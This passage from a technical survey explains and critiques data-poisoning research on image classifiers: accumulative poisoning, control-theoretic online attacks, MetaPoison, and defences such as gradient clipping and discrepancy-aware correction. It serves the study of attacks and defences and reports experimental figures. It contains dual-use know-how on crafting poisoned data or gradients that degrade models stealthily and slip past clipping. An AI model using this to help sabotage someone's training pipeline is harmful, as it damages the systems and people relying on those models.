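Pang and colleagues make a bigger approximation when they evaluate the slope of φ at the current parameters $\theta_t$. The attacker wants the slope at the parameters the model will have when the trigger arrives, but these are unknown during the preparation. Using $\theta_t$ instead is a mild assumption near the end of the preparation, but at the start of a 1,000-step preparation, the model will still be updated 1,000 times before the trigger arrives. The attacker recomputes the direction at every step to adjust for changes in the model, but never plans the steps jointly.

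The working objective also omits the tolerance γ. Alignment with the clean gradient helps keep the model accurate but does not guarantee it, so in the online experiments Pang and colleagues stop the preparation if accuracy falls below a set level, such as 80% on CIFAR-10.

Finally, the method assumes that the attacker knows the trigger batch from the start. This assumption is easy to meet if the attacker supplies the batch, but much harder if the batch is clean and drawn from other people's data.

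### Altered images

The paper's two kinds of experiment give very different results. In the first, which simulates online learning, the attacker alters images within a per-pixel limit. The model is the ResNet-18 from the one-step experiments, trained for 40 passes over clean CIFAR-10 data before the attack. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses in the single update on the trigger batch.

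| Pixel limit | Plain poisoned batch | After preparation | After preparation, trigger images adjusted throughout | Same, with raised momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1.27 | 3.31 | 5.26 | 6.72 |
| 16/255 | 2.53 | 3.54 | 8.92 | 11.09 |
| 0.1 | 2.86 | 6.91 | 11.04 | 11.99 |

The largest fall, 11.99 points, was from 81.34% to 69.35%. Preparation therefore multiplied the damage by about four at the loosest pixel limit. Preparation only doubled the damage, from 5.38 to 11.17 points, in the version of the network with group normalization, where a plain poisoned batch was already more harmful.

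After the preparation, even a clean trigger batch lowered accuracy by 3.95 points, though it would have slightly helped the original model.

These runs poisoned every image in every preparatory batch. Pang and colleagues note that two such passes after 40 clean ones make up only 4.76% of all the data the model has seen. That figure is correct, but it understates how much access the attacker needs, because the attacker controls the whole stream during the attack. In a separate test, they varied the share of each batch that was poisoned. At 10%, the trigger update lowered accuracy by 6.23 points if the attacker kept adjusting the trigger images and by 2.15 points if not. The largest drop in that test was 12.40 points, at a share of 60%, but the preparation had already lowered accuracy to 78.54% before the trigger update.

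The last column of the table needs a separate warning because Pang and colleagues raise the momentum factor from the usual 0.9 to 1.1 during the preparation. Momentum carries past gradients forward and multiplies them by this factor at every step, so old gradients grow by a tenth each step instead of shrinking by a tenth. After 50 steps, a gradient counts 117 times as much as when it arrived, whereas at 0.9 it would have almost vanished.

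An attacker who only alters data can't raise the momentum, because it is a setting of the learner's optimizer. Someone who could change the training settings would have little need for disguised images. The paper also has no run that combines clean data with the raised momentum, so readers can't tell how much of the added damage comes from the poison and how much from an unstable optimizer. For a data-only attacker, the largest fall in the table is 11.04 points. Raising the momentum adds little to that figure, but with a clean trigger batch it more than doubled the fall, from 3.95 to 8.23 points.

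Momentum complicates the measurement, even at a coefficient of 0.9, because standard optimizers carry their running average of gradients into the trigger step. The preparatory gradients therefore contribute to that update whatever the trigger batch contains.

### Altered gradients

In the paper's main result, a single update on a clean trigger batch cuts the model's accuracy from 82.09% to 27.66%. The experiment simulated federated learning, with the attacker altering gradients directly. The preparation ran for 1,000 steps, and the server capped the length of each gradient at 10.

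In this setting the damage built up steadily with the length of the preparation. At the same setting of the attack, Pang and colleagues found the following accuracies after the trigger update:

| Length of preparation | Clean trigger batch | Poisoned trigger batch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 84.12% | 68.68% |
| 100 steps | 77.69% | 61.92% |
| 200 steps | 63.02% | 34.36% |
| 500 steps | 41.71% | 15.59% |

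Pang and colleagues assume a very powerful attacker that knows everything about the model, even the random seeds. They also let it cancel the honest participants' contributions. If the attacker knows what the others will send, a single participant can send the desired total minus everyone else's share. One malicious participant in 100 is then enough, provided that the server doesn't limit the size of individual gradients before adding them up. If it does, each malicious participant can contribute only up to the limit, so the attacker needs more of them.

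Most gradients that a malicious participant could send cannot be produced by any batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images, even if the images don't have to look normal. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the attacker can choose about 307,000 numbers per batch, while the network has about 11 million parameters.

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) compared an attacker who sent malicious gradients with one who searched for images whose gradients approximated them. Both knew the current parameters and could recompute their attack at every training step, but neither saw the clean batch.

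When the attacker controlled 1% of each batch, all three gradient attacks held a small convolutional network at about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the level of guessing. Two of the image versions did little more than slow training. The third made training diverge in three runs out of four when the learner used plain gradient descent. It failed against Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients. Even with 20% poison, the network's best accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 62.1%, though reaching it took 22 passes through the data instead of four. The attack also weakened as Bouaziz and colleagues required the images to stay closer to real photographs.

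So poisoned data can sometimes destroy a network as malicious gradients do. But these attackers did not have to keep accuracy up beforehand, and their success was inconsistent. The 54-point fall in the federated experiment was not achieved with slightly altered photographs.

### Gradient clipping

Clipping limits a gradient's Euclidean (ℓ2) length but not its direction, so it separates the harm caused by a poisoned update's length from the harm caused by its direction. The table shows accuracy after the trigger update in the federated experiments. The plain attack is the one-step attack with its loss scaled up.

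| Attack | No clipping | Limit 10 | Limit 1 | Limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, loss × 20 | 41.12% | 72.07% | 83.39% | 83.68% |
| Plain, loss × 50 | 10.18% | 72.07% | 83.14% | 83.66% |
| Accumulative, headline setting | 21.73% | 27.66% | 69.54% | 80.98% |
| Accumulative, strongest setting | 11.17% | 21.17% | 61.87% | 76.55% |

With a limit of 10, the two plain attacks end at the same accuracy because clipping cuts their gradients to the same length. The model started at 83.38%, so the direction of the gradient alone, at the permitted length, lowers accuracy by about 11 points. The other 62 points lost at a factor of 50 came from the gradient's extra length.

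The same limit hardly weakens the accumulative attack, because clipping restricts the size of each step but not the sum of many steps. Ignoring momentum, at a learning rate of 0.1 and a limit of 10, one update can move the parameters by at most 1, but 1,000 updates in the same direction can move them by up to 1,000. With a limit of 1, the model still ended about 14 points below its starting accuracy at the headline setting. A limit of 0.1 prevented most of the damage, though accuracy still fell by nearly seven points at the strongest setting.

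The protection also depends on how the server measures gradient length. If it limits each entry separately, a limit of 1 allows a gradient over 11 million parameters to reach a Euclidean length of about 3,300. Under that rule, the plain attack with a factor of 50 still reduced accuracy to 42.49%. After 100 passes of clean training instead of 40, a per-entry limit of 1 stopped the plain attack completely, but an accumulative attack still reduced accuracy to 25.45%, with or without the limit.

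Clipping was a known defence before accumulative poisoning. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, observed that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be longer than those of clean ones and to point in different directions. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish pictures of dresses and coats, and added poison equal to 40% of the clean data. When the poison was randomly mislabelled examples, the classifier lost 2.8% of its accuracy without clipping and 1.1% with it. Clipping gave no protection against a stronger attack with optimized examples, which reduced accuracy by 17.8% without clipping and 21.7% with a tight limit. Hong and colleagues also added random noise to the gradients to blur differences in direction, but this didn't help against either attack.

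Clipping slows ordinary training because it also shortens the gradients from clean data. In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 86.3% accuracy on 100 further clean batches at a high learning rate. Accuracy fell to 84.4% without clipping but only to 86.2% with it, a difference they attribute partly to the slower training. Slower training helped in that test, but it would not help a system that has to keep up with new data, which is the usual reason for training in real time.

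### Comparing the model with its past self

Clipping treats honest and malicious data alike. To tell them apart, Zhu and colleagues use something that the attacker's calculation leaves out. The attacker fits each poisoned image to the current model, but the learner usually also has saved copies of older versions. Memorization discrepancy is the difference between the two models' predictions on the same image:

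$$\mathbb{D}\big(f(x;\theta_{t-k}),\,f(x;\theta_t)\big)$$

Here $f$ gives the model's probabilities for each class, $k$ is how far back the older copy lies, and $\mathbb{D}$ measures the distance between probability distributions. Most of the experiments use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for $\mathbb{D}$. Predictions on clean images also change during training, so the defence relies on predictions for poisoned images changing more.

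On a ResNet, poisoned images had a higher average discrepancy than clean ones at every interval tested. With a copy of the model from 20 passes earlier, the averages were 1.58 for poisoned images and 0.47 for clean ones. On VGG-11, poisoned images had the lower average at most intervals up to 24 passes, and their average was clearly higher only from 28. The paper supports the measure with a theorem, but the proof assumes that differences in predictions are proportional to differences in loss. The measurements fit that assumption in the stable part of training but not in the earliest passes.

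The defence built on this measure, Discrepancy-aware Sample Correction, repairs suspicious images and keeps them in the training data. If an image's discrepancy exceeds a threshold, the learner adjusts the image's pixels slightly to lower the loss on its label, then measures the discrepancy again. It repeats this until the discrepancy falls below the threshold or it reaches a fixed number of adjustments. An older defence based on adversarial training makes the same kind of correction to every image, which damages clean ones.

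Zhu and colleagues tested the defences in simulated online learning with altered images. The attacker sent preparatory batches until the training loss crossed a threshold and then sent the trigger. On CIFAR-10, with a model that started at 86.3%, the accuracies were:

| Defence | After 100 clean batches | After preparation | After trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 75.7% | 50.4% |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2% | 79.7% | 75.1% |
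| Correcting every image | 77.2% | 80.1% | 75.3% |
| Discrepancy-aware correction | 84.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% |

The selective correction clearly improves on correcting everything, since it avoids most of the harm to clean data. Compared with clipping, it was only about two points better under attack and 1.5 points worse on clean data. On CIFAR-100 it was 1.6 points better under attack, which is close to the variation between runs, and 5.2 points worse on clean data. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the two defences were within half a point of each other under attack. Correction is also slower, taking 0.32 seconds per CIFAR-10 batch against 0.025 with clipping, and the rule flagged 28% of clean images for repair.

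The attack in this test was not very stealthy. The preparation lasted one batch without a defence and three batches with the defences. In the undefended case, it had already caused a drop of more than ten points before the trigger arrived. The results therefore apply to a short, aggressive attack, and the slow preparation that makes accumulative poisoning hard to notice remains largely untested in the online setting.

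Zhu and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows about the measure and tries to keep the discrepancy low. As this attacker put more weight on hiding, the fall caused by the trigger shrank from 30.0 points to 5.4. But they ran this test on a learner with no defence, so it is unclear how much of the weakened poison the correction would catch. The threshold may also need readjusting when the saved copy changes. When they replaced the copy from pass 20 with one from pass 30 and left the threshold alone, the fall after the trigger grew from 3.8 to 13.6 points. Readjusting the threshold brought it back to 4.0.

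In federated learning the server has no access to the images, so it can't repair them. Zhu and colleagues instead used the discrepancy to decide when to clip. After 500 steps of preparation, accuracy was 69.23% without a defence, 78.95% with ordinary clipping and 79.84% with selective clipping. They report accuracy only during the preparation, so the comparison doesn't include the trigger update, which caused most of the damage in the main experiment.

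## Attackers that plan several updates ahead

The accumulative attacker of Pang and colleagues prepares for a later batch, but chooses each preparatory step separately, using the direction that looks best at the current parameters. An attacker could instead choose a whole sequence of poisoned examples together and accept a poor result now for a better one later. Control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, has standard tools for this kind of problem.

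### Poisoning as a control problem

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2020), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the learner as a system that the attacker steers. At time $t$ a clean example $z_t$ arrives. The attacker sees it, along with the current parameters $\theta_t$, and replaces it with $a_t$. The learner then makes one update and moves to $\theta_{t+1}$. In the language of control, $\theta_t$ and $z_t$ make up the state, $a_t$ is the action, and every step has a cost:

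$$g_t = g_{\text{change}}(z_t,a_t)+\lambda\,g_{\text{goal}}(\theta_t)$$

The first term measures how far the attacker has moved the example, and the second measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants. The constant λ sets the balance between them. The attacker minimizes the expected value of $\sum_t \delta^t g_t$, where the discount factor δ is slightly below 1, so later steps get less weight. At δ = 0.99, the value of $g_t$ 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as the current one.

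To compute that expectation, the attacker would have to know the distribution that future examples come from. Zhang and colleagues avoid this requirement with model predictive control. The attacker draws $h$ plausible future examples from the data seen so far, works out the best $h$ actions for them, and carries out only the first action. When the next real example arrives, the attacker plans again. With $h=1$ this is the greedy attack, which minimizes the current cost and ignores later costs. Zhang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, training a network once, before the attack, to map each state to an action.

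They prove a bound on what the attacker loses by not knowing the true data distribution, but it is loose. At δ = 0.99 the bound is larger than the greatest possible total cost unless the estimated distribution is within about 0.01 of the true one. The case for planning therefore rests on the experiments. (A defender can use the same formulation. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) describes tuning a learning algorithm to be robust against an attacker who follows the best policy of this kind.)

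### Why the greedy attacker does so little

In the simplest experiment, the learner runs an online form of k-means, which sorts data into clusters around movable centers. Each new example pulls the centers, mainly the nearest one, towards itself. The data come from two bell curves centered on −1 and 1. The learner's two centers start at −2 and 2, and the attacker wants to move them to −3 and 3, the opposite direction from where clean data would take them. The learning rate is 0.01, λ is 10, δ is 0.99 and the stream has 500 examples. The planner looks 100 steps ahead according to the paper's text, but 80 according to the figure.

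| Attacker | Cumulative cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3643 |
| Greedy | 3372 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1267 |
| Planning | 1265 |
| Full knowledge of the future | 1256 |

The greedy attacker got 11% of the saving available to an attacker who knew the whole stream, and the planner got 99.6%. These results come from a single stream, but the gap is large. The greedy attacker shifted each example slightly and never brought the centers near their targets. The planner made large changes at the start to drive the centers outwards, then held them there with smaller ones.

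A one-parameter example shows how an attacker can do badly by considering only the next update. Let the model be a single number that moves a hundredth of the way towards each new example, so $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+0.01\,(a_t-\theta_t)$. Clean examples are all 0, the attacker wants the model at 1, and each step adds a penalty of $a_t^2+10\,(\theta_{t+1}-1)^2$, which the attacker tries to keep low. Raising an example by 1 raises the next model by only 0.01, so a greedy attacker makes small changes. It settles on examples of about 0.09, which hold the model at 0.09. But 99% of each change's effect on the model survives each later update. An attacker who also counts these later effects, discounted at 0.99 per step, settles on examples of about 0.83, which hold the model at 0.83. Once the model has settled, the penalty per step is 10 with no attack, 8.3 for the greedy attacker and 0.97 for the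 one who plans ahead.

The greedy attacker in this example solves the one-step problem exactly, so Taylor error can't explain why it does badly. In the clustering test, the greedy attacker also minimizes the actual cost after the actual update, without linearizing. The gap between 3372 and 1265 therefore measures only the harm of a short horizon. Gradient alignment has this problem too, along with the error from its first-order approximation of each update.

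It is less clear how much of that gap would carry over to other attacks, because it depends on the attacker being penalized for every change. If the attacker in the one-parameter example could use any value up to 1 without penalty, the greedy attacker and the planner would both choose 1 every time. An attacker with a fixed pixel limit and no reason to stay below it is in much the same position, and won't make the mistake of choosing changes that are too small.

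An attacker may not need to plan even when it is penalized for changes. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, study an attacker who shifts the labels in a stream towards chosen values. Their greedy attacker looks only one update ahead but multiplies the penalty after that update by a large constant. For a linear model with $D$ inputs, they find that the right constant is $D/\beta$, roughly the number of updates over which the model forgets an example. In the one-parameter example the corresponding constant is 100, and with it the greedy attacker settles at 0.91, the best value to hold if later penalties are not discounted.

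With the constant tuned on past data, this attack did only slightly worse than one with full knowledge of the future, against both the linear model and a simple nonlinear one. Margiotta and colleagues could not compute the full-knowledge attack for a two-layer network, so nobody knows whether the result holds there. Still, the result changes how to interpret the clustering test, where the greedy attacker failed because it lacked one number, an estimate of how long the effects last.

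A single number can correct the size of the attacker's changes but not their direction, which also matters. Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, consider a teacher who wants to bring a learner to a target model in as few examples as possible. The teacher can use any example up to a size limit without penalty. On three tasks, a greedy teacher who always minimized the remaining distance to the target needed 219, 241 and 310 examples, while planned sequences needed 151, 153 and 259. The learner takes larger steps when its predictions are further off, so the fastest route can be an indirect one, through models where the teacher can force large errors.

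### The real-data comparisons

Zhang and colleagues then ran attacks of 300 examples on ten tasks, five with k-means and five with online logistic regression. On all ten, the greedy attack did only slightly better than no attack. The planning attack matched the full-knowledge attacker on the seven tasks where it planned 80 steps ahead. On the other three, all with logistic regression, the researchers had it plan only 20 steps ahead to save computing time, and the reinforcement-learning attack beat it.

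Zhang and colleagues didn't run any task at both horizons, so this isn't a controlled test of the horizon's effect. Still, one would expect a loss at 20 steps, because in the one-parameter example the first 20 steps account for only a third of a change's total discounted effect, while the first 80 account for four fifths.

The greedy results for logistic regression have a more serious problem. The cost function printed in the paper adds the size of the change to the example and a term for the angle between $\theta_t$ and the target parameters. But $\theta_t$ is the model before the update, so changing the current example can't affect it, and a greedy attacker minimizes the cost by leaving the example alone. If the experiments used this cost, the greedy attack should have scored exactly the same as no attack, not slightly better. Whether or not they used it, these five comparisons provide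 little evidence of how well a sensible one-step attacker would do. Margiotta and colleagues explain that a greedy objective has to include the next training step because an action has no immediate effect on the learner. The k-means cost does include that step, so this problem doesn't affect the clustering result.

### Following one example through later updates

Attackers who know the whole stream in advance don't have to forecast anything. They can calculate how each example affects the final model. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, do this for a linear classifier that learns from one example at a time. The attacker may alter a limited number of examples and wants to know how the final loss depends on $x_i$, the features of example $i$. The chain rule gives

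$$\frac{\partial L(\theta_T)}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\partial L(\theta_T)}{\partial \theta_T}\;\frac{\partial\theta_T}{\partial\theta_{T-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial\theta_{i+2}}{\partial\theta_{i+1}}\;\frac{\partial\theta_{i+1}}{\partial x_i}$$

The product can be read from right to left: the example shifts the parameters at the next step, each later update changes that shift, and the first factor converts the result into a change in loss. Each middle factor is $I-\beta_t H_t$, where $\beta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$, so the product is the unrolled gradient from the background section with one example per step. Replacing all the middle factors with the identity gives gradient alignment, which assumes that later training does not change the shift.

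Computing the gradients for all $T$ examples with the usual backward pass takes time proportional to $Td^2$, where $d$ is the number of model parameters. This took little time with 400 examples and a few dozen parameters.

The formula also helps explain which positions in the stream the attacker should target. An example's effect on the final model depends on the learning rate when it arrives and on how much later updates shrink the shift it causes. With a constant or slowly falling learning rate, the attacks mostly altered examples near the end, where little training remained to undo the damage. With a learning rate that fell in proportion to $1/t$, they altered examples near the start, because the later updates were too small to undo much. When the attacker wanted to harm every model along the way and not only the last, the altered examples were closer to the start or, on some datasets,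 spread out over the stream.

An offline attack that ignored the order of the data did worse than the best of these attacks. The attacker had both a long horizon and knowledge of the future, so this comparison does not separate their effects.

### Short-horizon bias

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied the same difficulty in automatic learning-rate tuning in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*. They used a bowl-shaped loss in 1,000 dimensions, much steeper in some directions than in others. Its minimum moves randomly at each step to imitate the noise of training on small batches. A tuner chooses the learning rate and momentum for each of 250 steps. The final loss was 4.25 when the tuner chose all of them together and 63.86 when it chose each one greedily. Even the best constant setting did better than the greedy schedule, with a loss of 42.19.

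The greedy tuner cuts the learning rate early because this reduces the jitter in the steep directions and lowers the loss immediately. But the model then hardly moves in the flat directions, where most of the remaining reduction in loss is available. This happens only when there is both noise and uneven curvature. Without noise, greedy choices were as good as planned ones, and for plain gradient descent the same holds if all directions have equal curvature and equal noise. On a small network for MNIST digits, a schedule tuned for the first 100 steps left the training loss at 20,000 steps over a thousand times higher than a schedule tuned for all 20,000.

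A poisoner usually can't set the learning rate, so the bias towards small learning rates has no direct counterpart in poisoning, but the underlying trade-off does. A shift in a steep direction changes the loss more than a shift in a flat direction, but it fades faster. In the valley example, with its loss of $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2+10\,\theta_2^2)$ and a learning rate of 0.1, one clean update removes all of a shift in $\theta_2$ but only a tenth of a shift in $\theta_1$. An attacker who looks only one step ahead can't account for this difference.

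The finding that greedy choices are fine without noise or with even curvature does not carry over to data. *Less is More* (Das, Patel and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how much weight a learner should give to each source of training data. Several methods for this look one step ahead. One of them, DoGE, uses gradient alignment to help the learner, scoring each source by the inner product of its gradient with the validation gradient.

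Das and colleagues give a counterexample with one parameter and no noise. The first source has loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, the second $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$, and the validation loss is the same as the first, so all the weight should go to the first source. Suppose the model starts at $\theta=-10$. The validation gradient is −10 and the sources' gradients are −10 and −11, so the inner products are 100 and 110. The second source scores higher because its gradient is larger and, for now, points in the correct direction. They prove that, from a start far enough away and with a fixed number of updates, one-step lookahead drives the weight on the first source to 0. They differentiate through the step exactly, so Taylor error isn't the cause here either. A longer horizon, which need only grow with the logarithm of the starting distance, brings the weight as close to 1 as desired.

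Attackers who simulate the learner's updates, as the planner of Zhang and colleagues does, should look as far ahead as their computing power allows, but simulation is practical only for small models. Attackers who rely on derivatives instead face an error that grows with each update. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate how removing one example from one update would change the final loss. They use the same kind of product of derivatives as Wang and Chaudhuri, adapted to the AdamW optimizer. For a small network on MNIST, the rank correlation between these estimates and the results of actual retraining was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001, 0.29 at 0.0001 and 0.21 at 0.001.

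The estimates also got worse as more training steps followed the removed example. When Deng and colleagues used such scores to select helpful training data, looking a small or moderate number of steps ahead often worked at least as well as following the effect to the end of training. The best horizon was longer at lower learning rates. A poisoner using the same derivatives would also need a horizon long enough to capture later effects but short enough for the linear approximation to remain accurate.

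### Whether early damage lasts

Planning several updates ahead helps an attacker only if the damage lasts through later training. In the one-parameter example, clean data steadily undo the damage, with 37% remaining after 100 clean updates and less than 1% after 500. Neural networks may not recover this way, because early poisoning can move their parameters into a region that ordinary training doesn't leave.

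Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried to exploit one way this can happen. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit whose input is negative for every training example receives no gradient and can stay dead permanently. The attacker moves up to 100 of the 60,000 MNIST training images to the start of the training order, without altering any image or label. The attacker chooses them greedily, each time taking the image that most reduces the sum of one layer's weights after the update. The table shows how many percentage points test accuracy fell below that of normal training.

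| Images moved to the front | After one pass | After five passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.06 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 75 | 1.01 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

With 100 images the gap hardly closed, and the network finished at 95.04% instead of 95.93%. So a small amount of early damage may have lasted through some 300,000 further examples. But the evidence is thin, because there was one run per setting, and moving 20 images did more lasting harm than moving 50, which looks like noise. Li and colleagues also don't specify whether the chosen images came first in every pass or only the first. If they came first in every pass, the attacker was repeating the damage throughout training.

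The paper's larger effect came from added images. Li and colleagues put a model into a harmful state and computed a reference gradient there. They then made synthetic images, using cosine similarity to align the images' gradients with the reference. They added 200 of these images, all labeled as the same digit, to the shuffled training set of a freshly initialized network. For most digits, accuracy after five passes was about 86 to 88%, compared with about 96% normally. Some networks recovered, including the one that received 2,000 such images spread over all ten digits. These runs can't show how long early damage lasts, because the poisoned images stayed in the training set for all five passes.

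## MetaPoison: differentiating through a few training steps

An attacker who poisons offline training cannot plan from the current state of the victim's model, and the learner will use each poisoned image many times. Training for 200 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 125 takes 80,000 steps, far too many to unroll. In *MetaPoison* (2020), Huang, Geiping and colleagues unroll only two steps, but start from many partly trained networks.

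MetaPoison is a targeted, clean-label attack. Clean-label means that the altered images keep labels that look correct to a person. In the main example, the attacker slightly changes some pictures of dogs so that the trained model classifies one particular bird as a dog.

### The second step and its Hessian factor

Let $L_{\text{tgt}}$ be the loss on the attacker's chosen label for the target image. Write θ for the starting parameters, θ′ for the parameters after one update and θ″ for those after two:

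$$\theta'=\theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta L(P(S);\theta),\qquad \theta''=\theta'-\beta\,\nabla_\theta L(P(S');\theta')$$

The attacker wants a low $L_{\text{tgt}}(\theta'')$. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the poison is

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{tgt}}(\theta'')=-\beta\,M'g''-\beta\,M\,(I-\beta H')\,g''$$

Here $g''$ is the target gradient at θ″, and $M$ and $M'$ are the derivatives of the training gradient with respect to the poison at the first and second steps. $H'$ is the Hessian of the training loss at θ′.

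The term with $M'$ is the poison's direct effect on the second update. The other term is its effect on the first update, which the second update multiplies by $I-\beta H'$. Every later update contributes a factor of this form to an unrolled gradient. The gradient of a one-step objective, $-\beta M g'$, has no such factor.

Suppose the training loss is the valley from earlier, $\tfrac12(\theta_1^2+10\,\theta_2^2)$, and β is 0.1. The factor is then 0.9 in the gentle direction and 0 in the steep one. If $M$ is the same at both steps, the attacker's calculation gives the gentle direction a weight of 1.9 and the steep one a weight of 1. The ratio of these weights is 1 with one step, 1.9 with two, and close to 10 with a very long unroll, so the second step improves the weighting only slightly.

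### The case for a short unroll

Huang and colleagues defend the two-step limit partly with a theorem from *Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (2018). In that paper, Shaban, Cheng and colleagues consider a learner that trains for many steps and an optimizer that differentiates through only the last $K$. They prove that the error in the gradient shrinks exponentially with $K$ if the training loss is strongly convex around those last steps. Under further conditions, the optimizer converges to a stationary point even with $K=1$, despite the inaccurate gradient.

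The theorem fits MetaPoison poorly. It bounds the error from ignoring the early part of a finished run, whereas MetaPoison ignores nearly everything that happens after the poison's first effect. Deep networks also don't generally satisfy the theorem's convexity condition. Even where the theorem applies, exponential decay can be slow. In the valley example, 81% of the long-run effect in the gentle direction is still missing after two steps.

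The other arguments are more practical. Numerical errors build up over a long unroll, and *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) still describes exploding and vanishing gradients as a reason to estimate such derivatives without back-propagation. Huang and colleagues argue that an exact gradient for one long run would overfit the poison to that run's starting weights and batch order.

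MetaPoison shows that the attack can work even when the two-step calculation does not, on average, predict success. The paper uses a loss equal to the highest score of any other class minus the score of the attacker's chosen class, so the loss is negative exactly when the attack succeeds. In a test with poisoned frog images and a target airplane, the average loss after two updates fell from about 9 to about 4 during the first 25 rounds of adjusting the poison, then levelled off without going below zero. Networks trained from scratch on these images still misclassified the target, and the attack's success rate kept improving for up to 200 rounds, long after the two-step loss had stopped falling.

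Huang and colleagues attribute this to many small nudges adding up over training. In another test, they trained 72 networks at each of three poison levels. The loss settled around 12 without poison, near zero with 0.5% poison and around −6 with 5%. The two-step loss therefore predicts the final result poorly, but lowering it can still steer the victim's training toward the attacker's goal.

### Averaging over partly trained networks

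A direction computed on one network may be wrong for another. Huang and colleagues found that poison made with a single surrogate model overfits to its weights at that point in training and fails on newly initialized networks. They therefore average the target loss over 24 surrogates:

$$\min_P\;\frac1{24}\sum_{j=1}^{24}L_{\text{tgt}}(\theta_j'')$$

The surrogates are at different stages, from barely trained to 24 passes through the data. In each round, the attacker unrolls two poisoned updates from every surrogate, averages the losses and adjusts the images. Each surrogate then trains for one more pass on clean data. When a surrogate reaches the last stage, the attacker restarts it from new random weights.

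The victim's training run is one draw from a huge number of possible runs, and the average over surrogates estimates the poison's effect across them. Adding surrogates makes this estimate less dependent on any one set of weights, but it doesn't reduce the error from the short horizon, since all 24 calculations stop after two updates. If looking only two steps ahead gives the wrong direction, as short look-ahead did in the learning-rate experiments of Wu and colleagues, it may do so for all the surrogates.

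The surrogates also differ systematically from the victim because they advance on clean data, while the victim's parameters carry the accumulated effect of the poison. An earlier version of *MetaPoison* reports that advancing the surrogates on poisoned data, though more realistic, worked less well in practice.

### Results on CIFAR-10

For each pair of classes, Huang and colleagues made poison for 10 target images and trained six victims from scratch on each poisoned dataset, giving 60 trials. They counted a trial as a success only if the victim gave the target the chosen label. With 1% of the 50,000 training images poisoned, the attack succeeded in 40 to 90% of trials, depending on the classes and the network. Accuracy on other images hardly changed. Feature collision, an older clean-label method that makes a poisoned image resemble the target in a network's internal features, never succeeded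 against these victims.

The attack needed far fewer images when the victim started from a pretrained network that the attacker also had. About 25 poisoned images, or 0.05% of the training set, achieved a 100% success rate. Knowing the starting weights removes much of the uncertainty that the ensemble has to cover, and fine-tuning probably also moves the parameters less than training from scratch.

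The next table gives success rates at a 1% budget when the attacker's surrogates and the victim have different architectures. The ConvNet is a small six-layer network.

| Poison made on | ConvNet victim | ResNet-20 victim | VGG-13 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 90% | 48% | 87% |
| ResNet-20 | 72% | 72% | 85% |
| VGG-13 | 56% | 26% | 49% |

Poison made on the victim's own architecture is not always the most effective. Poison made on VGG-13 did much worse against VGG-13 than poison made on either of the other networks. Huang and colleagues suggest that batch normalization, which their VGG-13 lacks, may keep the poison from overfitting to the surrogates.

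Changes in the victim's training settings mattered less. In a separate test on the ConvNet, the success rate was 95% when the victim used the attacker's settings, 83% when it used a tenth of the learning rate, and 76% when it randomly cropped and flipped its training images. Against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service with an undisclosed architecture and training method, the attack succeeded in more than 15% of trials when 0.5% of the training data was poisoned.

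Ten targets give only a rough average success rate, because success varied a great deal between target images of the same class. For the main tests of different budgets, Huang and colleagues optimized 5,000 images together and then used subsets of them. In a direct comparison, 500 images drawn from such a set worked better than 500 optimized on their own, so the rates at a 1% budget benefit from optimizing ten times as many images as the victim receives.

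The method was much less effective at lowering overall accuracy. When Huang and colleagues replaced the single target with random batches of held-out images, the victim models' error rose by only a few percentage points. They suggest that targeting so many images at once puts too many constraints on the poison.

### Unrolling length and ensemble size

Huang and colleagues also varied the number of unrolled steps. One step gave clearly worse poison than two. The success rate stayed about the same from two to nine steps and was slightly higher at 12. In the valley example, the ratio of the weights rises from 1.9 at two steps to 6.1 at nine, so one would expect the success rate to improve more steadily if the missing curvature were the main limit on the attack.

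The ensemble made a larger difference. Poison made with a single surrogate was ineffective, and success rose with the size of the ensemble, levelling off at around 24 surrogates. Restarting the surrogates from new random weights raised the success rate from 51% to 60%. Huang and colleagues call this gain significant, but if each figure comes from 100 independent victims, the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors.

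The ensemble also accounts for most of the computation, because using 24 surrogates instead of one multiplies the work by 24, while adding a second step only roughly doubles it. Each poisoned image requires 5,760 forward and backward passes through a network, since the attacker repeats the two-step calculation for 24 surrogates in each of 60 rounds. Making 500 poisoned images took about six hours on one graphics processor.

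A NeurIPS reviewer of *MetaPoison* (2020) objected that its advantage might come from the ensemble instead of from solving the bilevel problem. The ablations partly support this, since the attack fails without the ensemble, but with the ensemble, differentiating through a second training step still helps. *Witches' Brew* (2020) later obtained high success rates by aligning gradients on a single model, so one-step objectives are not weak in general.

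### A version with first derivatives only

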